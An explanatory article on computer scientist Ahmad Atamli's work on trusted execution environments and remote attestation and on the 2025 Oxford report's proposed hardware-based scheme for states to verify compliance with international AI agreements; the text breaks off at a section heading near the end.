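# Ahmad Atamli on hardware-based verification for AI governance

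## Who is Ahmad Atamli, and what has he said about AI governance?

Ahmad Atamli is a computer scientist who works on hardware security and a lecturer in cyber security at the University of Southampton in England. Much of his research concerns protecting a program and its data from the rest of the computer. In July 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report Atamli co-wrote with 26 others. The report examines whether states could check each other's compliance with international agreements on artificial intelligence, and its answer depends heavily on the kind of hardware Atamli studies.

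States might want such checks because a government will rarely accept limits on its own AI work unless it can tell whether its rivals keep to the same limits. Harack and colleagues cite a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control and eventually made possible the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987.

Atamli has published nothing alone on AI governance, as far as searches under his name show. The 2025 report is the only known document that connects him to the subject. He has written a good deal about trusted hardware, and his views on it are easy to establish.

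### Career

Atamli earned a bachelor's degree in electrical and computer engineering from the Technion in Israel in 2012 and a doctorate in system security from Oxford in 2017, according to the University of Southampton's profile *Dr Ahmad Atamli*. Andrew Martin supervised him at Oxford. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher with the computer scientist Jon Crowcroft at the Alan Turing Institute in London. He returned to Oxford in 2019 as a lecturer in software engineering, then moved to Southampton to lead its research on hardware security. Neither university gives the year of the move.

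He also worked in industry before the Turing Institute, spending "many years" designing secure hardware and communication protocols, according to the University of Oxford's profile *Ahmad Atamli*, which does not name an employer. He was already publishing with Martin in 2014, which leaves little time for many years of full-time work between his two degrees, so the job probably overlapped with his studies.

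He has been lead researcher on a University of Southampton project on "trusted execution beyond the CPU", described in the university's *IOTEE*. The central processor, or CPU, has had strong protections for sensitive programs for some years, and the researchers set out to test a new standard for extending them to attached devices such as network cards and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, paid for the work, which ran from September 2023 to September 2025, according to the University of Birmingham's *IOTEE*. The latest paper on his Southampton publication list is from 2026 and concerns the security of chips for deep learning.

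### The link to NVIDIA

NVIDIA is the leading designer of AI chips, and Harack and colleagues name it and Huawei among the companies whose active participation might be required to add new verification features to chips. A connection between NVIDIA and one of the report's authors is therefore worth describing accurately.

Atamli is almost certainly the "Ahmad Atamlh" of Oxford named as an inventor on a US patent application from Mellanox Technologies, an Israeli maker of networking hardware that NVIDIA later bought. Mellanox filed the application, Atamlh, Arkin and Paneah (2019), *Trusted out-of-band memory acquisition for IOMMU-based computer systems*, in April 2018. It describes a way of reading a computer's memory that resists tampering by malicious software. Atamli was also in Oxford, and he knew the other two inventors, Ofir Arkin and Peter Paneah. In the acknowledgements of his doctoral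 thesis, Atamli (2017), *Partitioning the Trusted Computing Base of Applications on Commodity Systems*, he thanks his team at Mellanox and singles out both men. In 2019 Atamli, Crowcroft and Giuseppe Petracca published a paper on the same technique under nearly the same title as the patent application.

NVIDIA's more recent patents use the usual spelling, "Atamli", so attributing them to him requires separate evidence. Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors from US patent data, lists five patents issued between 2020 and 2025 on its *Ahmad Atamlh* page. Its two *Ahmad Atamli* pages list six more, two from 2024 on one and four from 2025 on the other. Two engineers, Yuval Itkin and Yaniv Strassberg, are co-inventors under both spellings. With "Atamlh" they worked on a secure controller for flash memory, and Pelletier (2023), in *Mellanox/Nvidia Assigned Four Patents*, gives that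 inventor's home as Oxford. With "Atamli" they worked on secure updates for a device's built-in software. The "Atamli" patents also include one on confidential computing and one on attestation, both central to his academic work. This evidence is circumstantial, but it is strong enough to treat all eleven patents as his.

His role at NVIDIA is much less clear. No public company profile, job title or employment dates for him have come to light. The patents show that he contributed to inventions whose rights the company holds, but not that he works there today. A patent issued in 2025 may record work from several years earlier, since the US patent office took two and a half years to grant the 2018 application and nearly three to grant the one for the flash controller. Mellanox filed the flash application in September 2020, after Atamli had become a lecturer at Oxford, which suggests that he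 combined industrial and academic work for at least a while, though it is unknown whether he still does.

### What he can answer for

The title page of the 2025 report lists the University of Southampton as Atamli's only affiliation. A reader could easily assume he was at Oxford or NVIDIA, given the report's Oxford publisher, his Oxford doctorate and the NVIDIA patents.

He is the 26th of the governance report's 27 authors. Harack and colleagues list authors "in approximately descending order of contribution" and say that each contributed ideas or writing, but that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. His part was therefore probably small, and it could have been anything from a few paragraphs to advice on the hardware. No breakdown of his contribution exists, and the title page does not match authors to chapters. In his thesis, by contrast, Atamli itemised his share of the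 papers he had written with others. For a 2017 paper on apps that abuse a phone's sensors, he claimed the analysis of the compiled applications, the definition of the attack scenarios and the discussion of related work.

The report's claims about treaties, states and data centers belong to its authors as a group, and Atamli's name on the title page does not show that he holds any particular one of them. Crediting him with the passages on confidential computing would be a guess, even though an NVIDIA patent on that subject names him among its inventors. He may have spoken about these matters in public, since Southampton describes him as a "renowned public speaker", but no talk or interview on AI governance has surfaced.

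### The basic concepts, in a house sale

Both his research and the 2025 report use a small vocabulary from computer security. An ordinary transaction is enough to introduce it.

Suppose an estate agent sells a house by sealed bids. Each buyer submits one offer through the agent's website, a program picks the highest, and the losing offers are supposed to stay secret. But the agent could read the bids early and tip off a friend, or secretly run a different program that lets the friend win. Because the agent owns the computer, the buyers have to trust the agent not to do either.

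A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) addresses the first worry. It is an area of the machine in which the hardware isolates code and data from everything else, including the operating system. On an ordinary computer, whoever controls the operating system can read what any program holds in memory. Atamli describes the usual protection as one-way, since the hardware shields the operating system from applications but doesn't shield applications from a malicious operating system. A TEE adds that second protection. In SGX, Intel's version, the processor encrypts the protected program's data whenever they leave the chip for main memory, so an agent who looked for the bids there would find only scrambled text.

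The buyers cannot see the agent's processor, and a dishonest agent could pretend to have a TEE. Their confidence has to start with the *hardware root of trust*, a secret key and some fixed logic that the manufacturer builds into the device. The fixed logic runs first and checks the next piece of software before it starts, and that software can then check a third piece. Nothing on the machine checks the root itself. Atamli states in his thesis that users can believe in the isolation, and in the hardware's reports about the software, if they trust the manufacturer and the design of the platform.

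Those reports are the answer to the second worry. *Remote attestation* is a signed report by which a device proves to a distant party what hardware and code it is running. In the house sale it would go like this:

1. As the auction program loads, the processor computes a hash of it, a short string that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single character of the program changes the hash. Security engineers call this hash a measurement.
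2. The processor signs the measurement with a key that only genuine hardware of that type can use, and the manufacturer certifies the key.
3. A buyer's phone checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the auction program that the buyers inspected beforehand. If the two match, the phone encrypts the bid so that only the TEE can read it, and sends it.

Attestation identifies the program but does not establish that it is fair, so someone still has to read the code to check that it picks the highest bid.

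*Confidential computing* means running code inside attested, hardware-protected environments so that even the machine's operator cannot read the data. Harack and colleagues use the term somewhat more broadly, to cover both the existing industry standard and any related technology that lets several parties obtain credible remote attestation from one another.

The buyers must still trust the *trusted computing base* (TCB), which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For the claim "the agent cannot read the bids", the TCB consists of the processor, its built-in software and the auction program. The agent's operating system is outside the TCB, so a fault there might crash the auction but should not expose a bid.

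Atamli takes his definition of "trusted" from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, which defines a trusted entity as one that "always behaves in the expected manner for the intended purpose". Calling a component trusted means only that someone relies on it. A *trustworthy* component is one whose behaviour has been convincingly validated, for example by formal analysis or code review.

A small TCB is easier to make trustworthy, since more lines of code mean more mistakes. It is also easier to attest. Atamli cites a study in which Lyle and Martin examined the measurements of a web server and a client PC and recorded 1,137 changes over 32 months, or about 35 a month. Most such changes would be routine updates, but a remote party has to recognise each one as legitimate to tell it from an attack. If the attestation covers only the auction program, the list of acceptable measurements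 stays short.

One more tool is useful when people must fix something now and reveal it later. A *cryptographic commitment* is a short string, usually a hash, that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Suppose a buyer fears that the agent will afterwards misreport what she offered. Before the deadline she publishes

c = H(b, r)

where b is her bid, r is a long random number that she keeps to herself, and H is a hash function. Nobody can work backwards from c to b. The random number is there because house prices are easy to guess: without it, a rival could hash every plausible price until one of them produced c. After the sale she discloses b and r, and anyone can recompute the hash and see that it equals c. She cannot cheat either, because finding a different bid and random number that give the same c is beyond any practical computer. The same method works for a file of any size, and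 in the 2025 report the things to commit to are the code and data of AI computations.

In this story the agent is the *Prover*, the party trying to show that it followed the rules, and each buyer is a *Verifier*. Harack and colleagues give these roles to states. The Prover tries to show credibly that it is keeping to an agreement, and the Verifier uses all the available information to judge whether it is. Under some agreements, every state would have both roles at once. Verification is harder between states because two rivals may not find a chip manufacturer they both trust, whereas house buyers can rely on one that has no interest in who gets the house. A government is also more likely than an estate agent to take a processor apart in a laboratory to extract its keys.

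## What did his research on trusted hardware find?

The main finding of Atamli's doctoral research was that a TEE protects a program only if the program's designers choose carefully what to put inside the TEE. By 2017 Intel and ARM had built isolation hardware into ordinary processors, but developers had no general method for using it. In his thesis Atamli compared ten systems, published between 2003 and 2016, that split programs into separately protected parts. Each suited a particular program or kind of attacker, and he found no common pattern that other developers could follow. Nine of the ten also relied on the operating system to keep the parts separate, so the separation fails if an attacker controls the operating system.

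According to Atamli, a designer wants to keep out a hostile operating system, limit the damage from bugs in the program itself, and keep the program reasonably fast. Putting an entire program in a TEE helps protect it from the operating system but does not limit the damage from its own bugs. Atamli knew of no design that achieved all three aims.

Atamli's thesis assumes an attacker who works entirely in software but can run any program on the machine, read all its memory and replace its operating system. It excludes physical attacks on the chip, which Atamli considered very costly, and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect traces such as timing. Its results therefore apply only partly to checks between states, where physical attacks are a real danger.

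### Samsung KNOX

Samsung KNOX keeps an employer's apps and data separate from the personal ones on a phone. It uses TrustZone, ARM's version of a TEE, which divides the processor into a "normal world" for ordinary software and one "secure world" for sensitive code. In *Analysis of trusted execution environment usage in Samsung KNOX*, Atamli-Reineh, Borgaonkar and colleagues (2016) studied how KNOX used this hardware and why attacks on it had succeeded. (Atamli published as Atamli-Reineh at the time.) The thesis describes two of the attacks, both discovered by other people.

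One attack targeted the check for tampering. KNOX records in a single bit whether a phone has been compromised, and code in the secure world is supposed to check that bit before the protected workspace opens. Attackers injected code into the normal world and replaced the function that requests a key from the secure world. Their version always returned the same key, so the phone never called the secure world, and the attack worked without any flaw in the isolation itself.

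The other attack was on copied text. KNOX kept its clipboard unencrypted and shared it among all the apps in the workspace. Software outside the workspace was not supposed to read the clipboard, but one function gave access to the data without checking which program had called it.

As a remedy, Atamli proposed giving each protected workspace its own TEE, encrypting the clipboard there, and checking the tamper bit on entry, but he did not build this design. It relied on Intel's SGX, which can run many TEEs side by side. TrustZone offers only one, so Samsung could not simply have adopted the design on the phones it was selling.

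### Four ways to divide a program

Atamli-Reineh and Martin (2015), in *Securing Application with Software Partitioning*, had already proposed a more general method. They set out four ways of dividing a program among TEEs, which the thesis later refined:

- **Whole application.** Nearly all the code and data go into one TEE.
- **Single TEE.** One TEE holds only the secrets, such as keys and passwords, and the code that handles them.
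- **Individual TEEs.** Each secret gets its own TEE, along with the code that uses it.
- **Hybrid.** There are several TEEs, but secrets that belong together share one. A server might have one TEE for each user.

The choice affects how much code has to be trusted. If S is the size of the TCB inside each TEE, then by definition

S(whole) ≥ S(single) ≥ S(hybrid) ≥ S(individual).

Splitting a program into many small parts keeps the TCB small, but it has drawbacks. The processor takes time to enter and leave a TEE, and a finely divided program does so more often. The program also needs several copies of some code. TEEs that exchange data need an authenticated and encrypted link, called a trusted channel, and each channel is another target for attackers.

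### The Heartbleed bug

OpenSSL is a widely used library that encrypts web connections. Its Heartbleed bug was in a minor feature, the "heartbeat", which lets a client check that a connection is still open. The client sends the server a short message and asks for it back. The faulty code did not check the length of the request, so a malicious client could send a few bytes and ask for many more. The server then returned whatever lay next to the message in memory, which could include encryption keys, usernames and passwords.

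Putting all of OpenSSL into one TEE would not have stopped this, because the heartbeat code would have been in the same TEE as the keys, and the hardware lets code inside a TEE read everything else there. Remote attestation would not have helped either, because the measurement would have matched the genuine OpenSSL code, which contained the bug. Atamli-Reineh and Martin conclude that a TEE is "not a silver bullet against vulnerabilities in code". Similarly, a Verifier that receives an attestation of an AI program could not conclude from it that the program has no vulnerabilities.

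The single-TEE design does better by putting the keys and the code that negotiates them inside the TEE. The heartbeat code stays outside, so if it reads too far into the TEE's memory, it gets only encrypted data. But the web server's usernames and passwords are still exposed, and all users' keys are stored together, so a bug inside the TEE could reveal every key.

Individual TEEs separate the users. Each connection has one TEE for negotiating its key and another for exchanging data, and the server's long-term private key has a separate TEE, so ten connections need 2 × 10 + 1 = 21 TEEs. The hybrid uses one TEE per connection plus a shared one for code that stores no secrets, for a total of 11.

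To test the idea, Atamli ran a small web server with a vulnerable version of OpenSSL and attacked it. A search tool found a key in the data the server returned. He then moved the sensitive code into SGX and repeated the attack several times, and the tool found no keys. Running many copies of the same TEE proved difficult, so he built the design for only one connection. The test therefore showed that the keys were safe from the heartbeat code, but it did not show that users were safe from one another, which is the hybrid's main advantage over a single TEE.

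The thesis also rates the four designs against six published vulnerabilities in the Apache web server and four in OpenSSL. The table combines those ratings with the 2015 paper's counts of TEEs and channels.

| Design | TEEs for ten OpenSSL connections | Trusted channels per connection | Apache flaws mitigated | OpenSSL flaws mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole application | 1 | 0 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 4 |
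| Single TEE | 2 | 0 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Individual TEEs | 21 | 3 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |
| Hybrid | 11 | 2 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 |

(The "single TEE" row shows two because the 2015 version of that design used two.)

These scores are less decisive than they look. Atamli describes an actual attack for only one of the ten flaws, Heartbleed, and rated the others by reasoning about where each flaw lies. He also chose flaws that, like Heartbleed, leak information from memory, and partitioning is well suited to those. The thesis also gives inconsistent counts of the Apache flaws that the single-TEE design stops, with two in the text and four in the table. The failure of the whole-application design is the firmest result, since it follows directly from how a TEE works.

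### The cost in speed

Protection slows a program down. When Atamli isolated Apache's login code and the OpenSSL library in separate TEEs, delays rose by 20% to 60%.

He measured the slowdown in more detail on SQLite, a common database program. In his version, each client connects to its own TEE, and a shared TEE reads the commands and encrypts every field before it reaches the disk. Each row also carries a hash of its contents, which reveals whether an attacker has swapped one encrypted value for another. Adding a row took 12% longer than in ordinary SQLite, deleting one 30%, reading one 46% and updating one 84%. Updates slowed the most because the program has to decrypt the whole row, compute a new hash and encrypt the new value. Atamli had designed the system to favour reading.

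He concludes that careful partitioning affects performance "only marginally". That is fair for adding rows, where throughput with small entries fell from about 79,000 requests a second to 72,000, but it understates the effect on updates. A TEE on his machine could hold at most 128 megabytes, so a larger table would have to be loaded in pieces.

In return, the trusted code was short, with close to 4,000 lines in the shared TEE and about 2,500 in each client's TEE, not counting the code for the encrypted connection to the client. Atamli considered this small enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that code meets its specification, whereas a program like Apache is far too large. He did not carry out such a proof, and a complete one would also have to cover the connection code he left out. Even so, a Verifier could far more realistically inspect 4,000 lines than several hundred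 thousand.

### Attesting a phone to a bank

The part of the thesis closest to AI verification is a login system for mobile banking that relies on remote attestation. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a component that stores keys and keeps a tamper-resistant record of measurements. On the Nokia phone Atamli used, the TPM was a program running in TrustZone's secure world.

The TPM keeps its record in registers that software can add to but cannot simply overwrite. Adding a measurement m changes a register's value from R to the hash H(R, m). The final value therefore depends on every item added and on their order. When a customer registers, the TPM encrypts her bank credentials so that it will release them only when the registers hold the right values. A later login works like this:

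1. The operating system measures the banking app and adds the result to a register.
2. The customer types her PIN, and the TPM adds a hash of it.
3. The TPM releases the credentials if the registers reflect the right app, the right PIN and an activation key that the bank issued at registration.
4. The TPM signs the register values, and the phone sends them to the bank.
5. The bank compares them with its list of approved values and, if they match, accepts the login.

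If the bank finds a security flaw in a version of the app, it can remove that version from its list, and phones running it will no longer pass the check.

Atamli broke into the phone's operating system and tried to guess the PIN. The TPM locked for five minutes after ten wrong attempts. He timed five TPM operations, which took between 0.4 and 1.2 milliseconds each, but he did not time the release of the credentials, which every login needs.

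The protocol's first step is a weak point because it relies on the operating system to measure the app correctly, even though Atamli criticises earlier systems for trusting the operating system. A signature shows that the TPM reported a value, but that value is only as reliable as the software that measured the app. Atamli assumes that the phone checks the operating system at startup, but an attacker may take control of it later. He also acknowledges that a malicious app could record the PIN as the customer types it.

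### Watching a machine from outside

A different approach is to collect the evidence with separate hardware. Atamli, Petracca and Crowcroft (2019) used this approach in *IO-Trust* to detect malicious software. A detector that runs on the same processor as the malware can't be fully trusted, because the malware may have altered the data the detector reads. Their method reads the machine's memory directly from a device attached to PCIe, the internal connection between a computer's processor and its network cards and GPUs.

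On modern computers, when a device requests data, a component called the IOMMU translates the address in the request into a real location in memory, using tables that the operating system controls. Malware that has taken over the operating system can change these tables so that the device reads a harmless region instead of the infected one.

The Mellanox patent application by Atamli and colleagues describes a way around this. Each PCIe request includes a two-bit field showing whether its address has been translated. The device sets the field to "translated" even though no translation has taken place, so the IOMMU normally skips the tables and fetches the real location, and no software can interfere. If something blocks the request, the device can treat that as a sign of tampering.

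A malicious device could use the same technique to read memory it should not have access to. *IO-Trust* argues that the technique is a security tool rather than a vulnerability, at least on some platforms, but anyone who relies on it has to trust the device. The technique is also of limited use for inspecting a TEE, since a device that reads SGX's protected memory gets only encrypted data. It is better suited to checking the operating system than a confidential computation.

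Atamli was working on such devices in industry at the time. The analyst firm KuppingerCole (2019) listed him in a conference programme as chief researcher and architect of security at Mellanox, where he led work on network cards that could serve as a separate trusted domain. He said one advantage of this approach was that it leaves the main processor's full capacity to its users.

### From processors to accelerators

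The TEEs in Atamli's thesis protected only what ran on the CPU. Extending that protection to GPUs is difficult because a CPU with a TEE stops other devices from reading the protected memory. NVIDIA works around this for its H100 GPU with driver software inside the CPU's TEE, which passes data to and from the GPU through an encrypted buffer in ordinary shared memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that the GPU's protection cannot work without the CPU's. A Verifier would therefore have to trust both.

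Some of the NVIDIA patents that name Atamli as an inventor are in this area. Patent Leaderboard lists *Confidential computing with device memory isolation*, issued in March 2025, and *Maintaining data confidentiality in shared computing environments*, issued in September 2025. The titles fit the needs of data centers where customers share machines, but they do not show how the inventions work or whether NVIDIA's products use them.

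His Southampton project, IOTEE, was about the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard meant to work across manufacturers. TDISP is an addition to PCIe that lets a CPU's TEE check a device and then admit it to the protected area, so the two can share protected memory directly. The University of Southampton describes a plan to build an emulator of the protocol, model it mathematically and look for countermeasures to attacks. The plan covers attacks on hardware as well as software, which makes it more relevant to rival states than the thesis was. But the university's description gives only the project's aims, and whether TDISP can withstand such attacks is still unknown.

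## How would the 2025 report verify what a data center computes?

Satellite images can show a government roughly how large a rival's data center is, and other sources may indicate what hardware it contains. But the same chips can train a model that designs pathogens or one that forecasts the weather, and the building looks the same from outside either way. According to Harack and colleagues, even detailed power readings from the equipment inside do not yet reliably show what kind of work it is doing. Spies might find out more, but a state cannot count on that and may not want to publish what they learn for fear of exposing them.

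The alternative is for the rival to let inspectors in. An inspector who only walked through the building would see little more than racks and cables. Checking what the chips are computing would require access to the AI models, training data and algorithms, which companies and armies badly want to keep secret. Harack and colleagues point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective checks would have meant collecting information about the civilian biotechnology industry, possibly including trade secrets.

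The Prover also has to show that its chips did no forbidden work. It can easily produce a permitted model, but that does not rule out a forbidden one trained on the same chips a week later. The problem is manageable only because computing capacity is finite, so if the Prover can account for nearly everything its chips did, little capacity remains for hidden work.

### The ideal and an approximation

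Harack and colleagues call their goal *verifiable confidential computing*, in which the Prover's computations are hidden from everyone else, but the Prover can later prove what it did "exactly and completely", at a time and place it chooses. Completeness is the harder requirement. Verifiable computing, a separate and established technique, can prove that a machine performed a certain computation, but not that it performed no others. No existing system meets the definition, so the report describes a way to approximate it.

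Suppose two states agree not to train AI models on data that would help someone make a biological weapon. One of them, the Prover, trains a new model and wants to show the Verifier that it followed the agreement.

First, the Verifier's inspectors confirm that the Prover's data center matches its declared design and contains only the declared machines, connected in the declared way. After that, they return only when the Prover replaces or rearranges equipment, when the Verifier demands a visit, or for random checks. Between visits, cameras, acoustic detectors and other sensors watch for tampering. To keep the sensors from leaking data, the Verifier would get only aggregated readings, because power readings taken a thousand times a second can reveal the data a GPU is processing, even with confidential computing switched on.

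The next check is the digital perimeter, a boundary that data cannot cross without the Verifier noticing. The strictest version is an air gap, where the data center has no remote connections and couriers carry encrypted files in and out. A connected data center could instead send all its traffic through network hardware that records commitments to it. Another option is a gateway that encrypts everything leaving the building with keys from both states, so that neither can read a copy alone. None of these is fully secure, because the Prover might smuggle in a tiny transmitter or hide a message in the last digits of numbers that look like random noise. Harack and colleagues therefore recommend a perimeter only in combination with other checks.

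While the Prover trains its model as usual within the perimeter, the hardware produces cryptographic commitments to the code, inputs and outputs, and sends them to the Verifier. In the example, these would cover the training data, the training program and its settings, the finished model, and intermediate versions of it. After that, the Prover cannot swap in a harmless set of training data. It keeps the full records because it will have to produce them.

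### The neutral data center

The Prover would then send encrypted copies of the records to a mutually verified data center, which the two states would build and secure together. A neutral country or an international institution would run it. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave unless both states agreed. Each state might keep the right to erase or destroy the facility's memory devices if someone attacked it.

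The facility's location matters because the Verifier has secrets too. Its tests may draw on sensitive knowledge, such as knowledge of biological weapons, and a Prover that knew the tests could train a model to pass them. A facility on the Prover's territory would put the tests at risk, and one on the Verifier's territory would put the Prover's data at risk. Harack and colleagues think that hosting the facility would give a neutral country little power over the other two, and even less if several countries hosted such facilities.

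Inside, computers with confidential computing decrypt the records and compare them with the commitments that the Verifier already holds. If the records match, the checks can begin. A program that both states have read and agreed on might search the training data for banned material. The Verifier might then use secret tests to check whether the model knows things it could have learned only from such material.

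A secret test could be written to copy the Prover's data into its results. The Prover can guard against this by running its own automated checks on the hidden code and by agreeing beforehand on what kind of result may leave the facility. At the end, both states receive the results, and the facility deletes the Prover's data in a way the Prover can verify.

When automated checks give an unclear answer, the two states could call in a human assessor. The assessor would examine selected data inside the facility and send out a single bit per judgment, indicating compliant or not compliant. Because a person's memory cannot be wiped like a computer's, Harack and colleagues suggest that assessors might have to accept a ban on working for any state or major AI company for some years or, in an extreme case, live in isolation. They consider isolation unworkable in most situations.

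The scheme applies only to rules that a computer can check from digital records. On its own, it also cannot cover AI systems that use outside tools such as the Internet, as AI agents now often do, because data could enter and leave through those tools.

### Commitments from the chips

The scheme depends on the commitments being true and complete. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce them, and the rest of the scheme is the same for both. One uses the confidential computing features that leading AI chips already have.

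Because an NVIDIA GPU's protection depends on a CPU's TEE, the two have to be set up together. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper, set out the requirements and the main stages. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the details independently, by studying NVIDIA's public driver code and intercepting messages between the driver and an H100 GPU. Put together, the process runs as follows:

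1. The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. A firewall in the GPU now blocks the rest of the machine from its protected memory and from most of its controls.
2. The CPU creates a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that serves as its TEE. The operator assigns the GPU to it.
3. NVIDIA's driver, running inside the virtual machine, passes the GPU its management software. A small security processor on the GPU checks that NVIDIA signed the software before letting it start.
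4. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret through an exchange that an eavesdropper cannot reconstruct. From it they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.
5. The GPU sends a signed attestation report, and software in the virtual machine checks it.
6. If the report passes, the user's programs can run on the GPU.

Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's entire control register space, which took about 4.2 million reads. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the reads returned a value other than zero or an error. In confidential mode, only 0.02% did (1,042 fields), and almost all the others returned zero. The researchers could not tell what those 1,042 fields do, because NVIDIA does not publish their functions.

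The attestation in step 5 starts from a key that NVIDIA burns into each chip during manufacturing. The chip derives a second key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, and uses it to sign the report. The checking software follows a chain of certificates from the chip back to NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them. It then compares the report's measurements (up to 64) with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. This may not satisfy a state that distrusts NVIDIA or the US government, because NVIDIA vouches for the chip, the firmware and the reference values.

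Once work begins, data must cross the connection between CPU and GPU, which an attacker could tap. The sender encrypts each message and adds a tag computed from its contents, so the receiver can detect any change. Both ends also count the messages, so if an attacker records one and sends it again, the count will be wrong and decryption will fail. The GPU decrypts the data only after they reach its protected memory, where it computes on them unencrypted.

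According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, one virtual machine can use up to eight GPUs. The Hopper generation, which includes the H100, doesn't encrypt data moving directly between those GPUs, but the newer Blackwell chips do. A big training run uses far more than eight GPUs, so it would have to span many virtual machines, and their software would have to protect the links between them.

None of this was designed for arms control, and it fits that purpose imperfectly. An H100's attestation report identifies its firmware and settings, but not the AI program it runs or the data it processes. Commitments to the program and data would have to come from other attested software, most naturally a program in the CPU's TEE that hashes everything passing to and from the GPU.

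The other difficulty is that confidential computing normally protects a customer from whoever operates the machine, but in the report's scheme the Prover is probably both customer and operator. It might want to switch confidential mode off, run a forbidden job, and switch the mode back on. Attestation alone would not reveal this, because the attestations from before and after would be genuine. The Verifier therefore also needs some assurance that the chips did nothing in between.

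### Commitments from the network

The other approach leaves the AI chips as they are and puts new hardware on the network links between them. Each device keeps a full record of the traffic for the Prover and sends the Verifier a stream of commitments to it. A forbidden job would need data to reach the chips and results to come back, so it would leave a trace in the commitments even if the Prover never declared it.

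This approach suits rival states because they can check a network device more easily than an AI chip. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and there is no known way to inspect them all without destroying the chip. A device that only records and hashes traffic could use older, simpler chips that both states can examine or manufacture together. It would also work with AI chips that have no confidential computing features.

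The main obstacle is that chips training a model together exchange so much data that recording every link would be impractical. Harack and colleagues suggest placing the devices around *pods*, groups of dozens to hundreds of chips that work as a unit, and committing only to the data that enters or leaves each pod. It is an open question whether simple, trustworthy hardware can keep up even with that traffic. If the states cannot agree on one device, each could install its own on the same link. The two devices should produce identical commitments, and only the Prover's device would store the data.

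Such records do not directly show what happened inside a pod, but with the full training record, the neutral data center could repeat selected steps and check whether the declared program and data produce the declared next version of the model. Small differences between runs complicate this check, because current AI hardware does not always produce identical results. Repeating a whole training run would take as much computation as the original.

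### Running both in parallel

Harack and colleagues suggest that states could use both methods together, because they depend on different hardware roots of trust. A Prover that extracted the secret key from a GPU could sign false attestations, but the network devices would still record the real traffic. To avoid detection, the Prover would have to defeat both systems and make their false records agree.

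The methods also make up for each other's weaknesses. Confidential computing gives good evidence of which program ran while the feature was switched on, but not of what the chip did at other times. The network record covers all traffic at all times but gives less evidence of the computing inside each pod.

Combining them takes care. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the network devices can commit only to the encrypted version, and the neutral data center needs the key to connect it with the original data. The Prover should never hand over a chip's permanent key, because the Prover's own security depends on it. Harack and colleagues propose that the chips' protected software create a new key for each job, which the Prover can safely reveal later. They also warn that complex combinations of cryptographic systems can fail in new ways.

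### How many jobs must the Verifier check?

Checking everything a data center does would be slow and expensive. Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of jobs instead, which the Verifier must choose after receiving the commitments. By then the Prover can no longer alter the records of those jobs.

The following numbers are purely illustrative. Suppose an agreement limits the computing power that may go into any one model. The Prover splits a forbidden training run into 1,000 small jobs and mixes them with 99,000 legitimate ones, so that 1% of the total break the rule. The Verifier receives commitments to all 100,000 and picks 300 at random. Each pick has a 99% chance of being a legitimate job, so the probability that the sample contains at least one forbidden job is

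1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Checking 0.3% of the jobs thus gives a 95% chance of catching the Prover. This chance depends much more on the number of jobs checked than on the total number of jobs, so 300 checks would work about as well for ten million jobs. Raising the chance to 99% takes 459 checks.

The result depends on what share of the jobs break the rule. If only 0.1% do, a sample of 300 has a 26% chance of including one, and the Verifier would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. Sampling is therefore good at catching large violations, such as a big disguised training run, but poor at catching a few dangerous uses of a model.

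The calculation also assumes that the commitments are true and complete, since a job missing from the list can never be picked, and that the check correctly identifies any forbidden job it examines. That may be hard, because a fragment of a huge training run can look much like an ordinary small one. If the check identified only half of the forbidden jobs, the chance of detection would fall from 95% to about 78%.

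### Pings, double encryption and licenses

Three further mechanisms could support the scheme. *Liveness pings* are messages that the Verifier sends to the Prover's hardware every few seconds. Only a device with the original secret key can answer them correctly, so the Prover has little time to disconnect a machine and tamper with it. But AI chips often break down, so a missed reply is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. Pings are also useless if the Prover has copied the key.

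*Double encryption* gives the Prover a reason to cooperate. The hardware locks a newly trained model with one key from each state before the model leaves the data center. The Prover can unlock its own copy only after the model passes the checks in the neutral data center and the Verifier releases its key. A Prover that has spent heavily on training would therefore want to settle any doubts quickly. The Verifier cannot read the model because it does not have the Prover's key.

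*Licensing* can stop a violation before it happens. The hardware runs at full capacity only while it holds a signed license, which expires after a set time. The Prover could submit its training plan, including the data and code it intends to use, to the neutral data center and receive a license only if the plan passes.

Who issues the licenses is a political choice. If the Prover runs the system and the Verifier only watches, the Prover can leave the agreement with all its chips working. Letting the Verifier run it would discourage the Prover from leaving, but would also give a rival the power to switch off the Prover's hardware. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear deterrence, in which each side accepts being vulnerable because the other is too. The states could also divide the power to issue licenses among several parties, but if every party had to approve, any one of them could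 shut the chips down.

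## How feasible is this verification, and what must be trusted?

States cannot yet verify rules about what data centers compute, according to Harack and colleagues, but they probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. This is a forecast, since nobody has built the whole scheme. To make it more robust, they adopt four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train a large model across many scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement has to cover small sites as well as large ones.
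- Algorithms may improve quickly, so that the same computing power produces far more capable models.
- Armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Future treaties may have to govern even that secret work in detail.

The scheme is supposed to work even if all four assumptions turn out to be true. But they concern AI and politics rather than the security of the hardware, where later research has found the most problems.

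### What states could verify, and when

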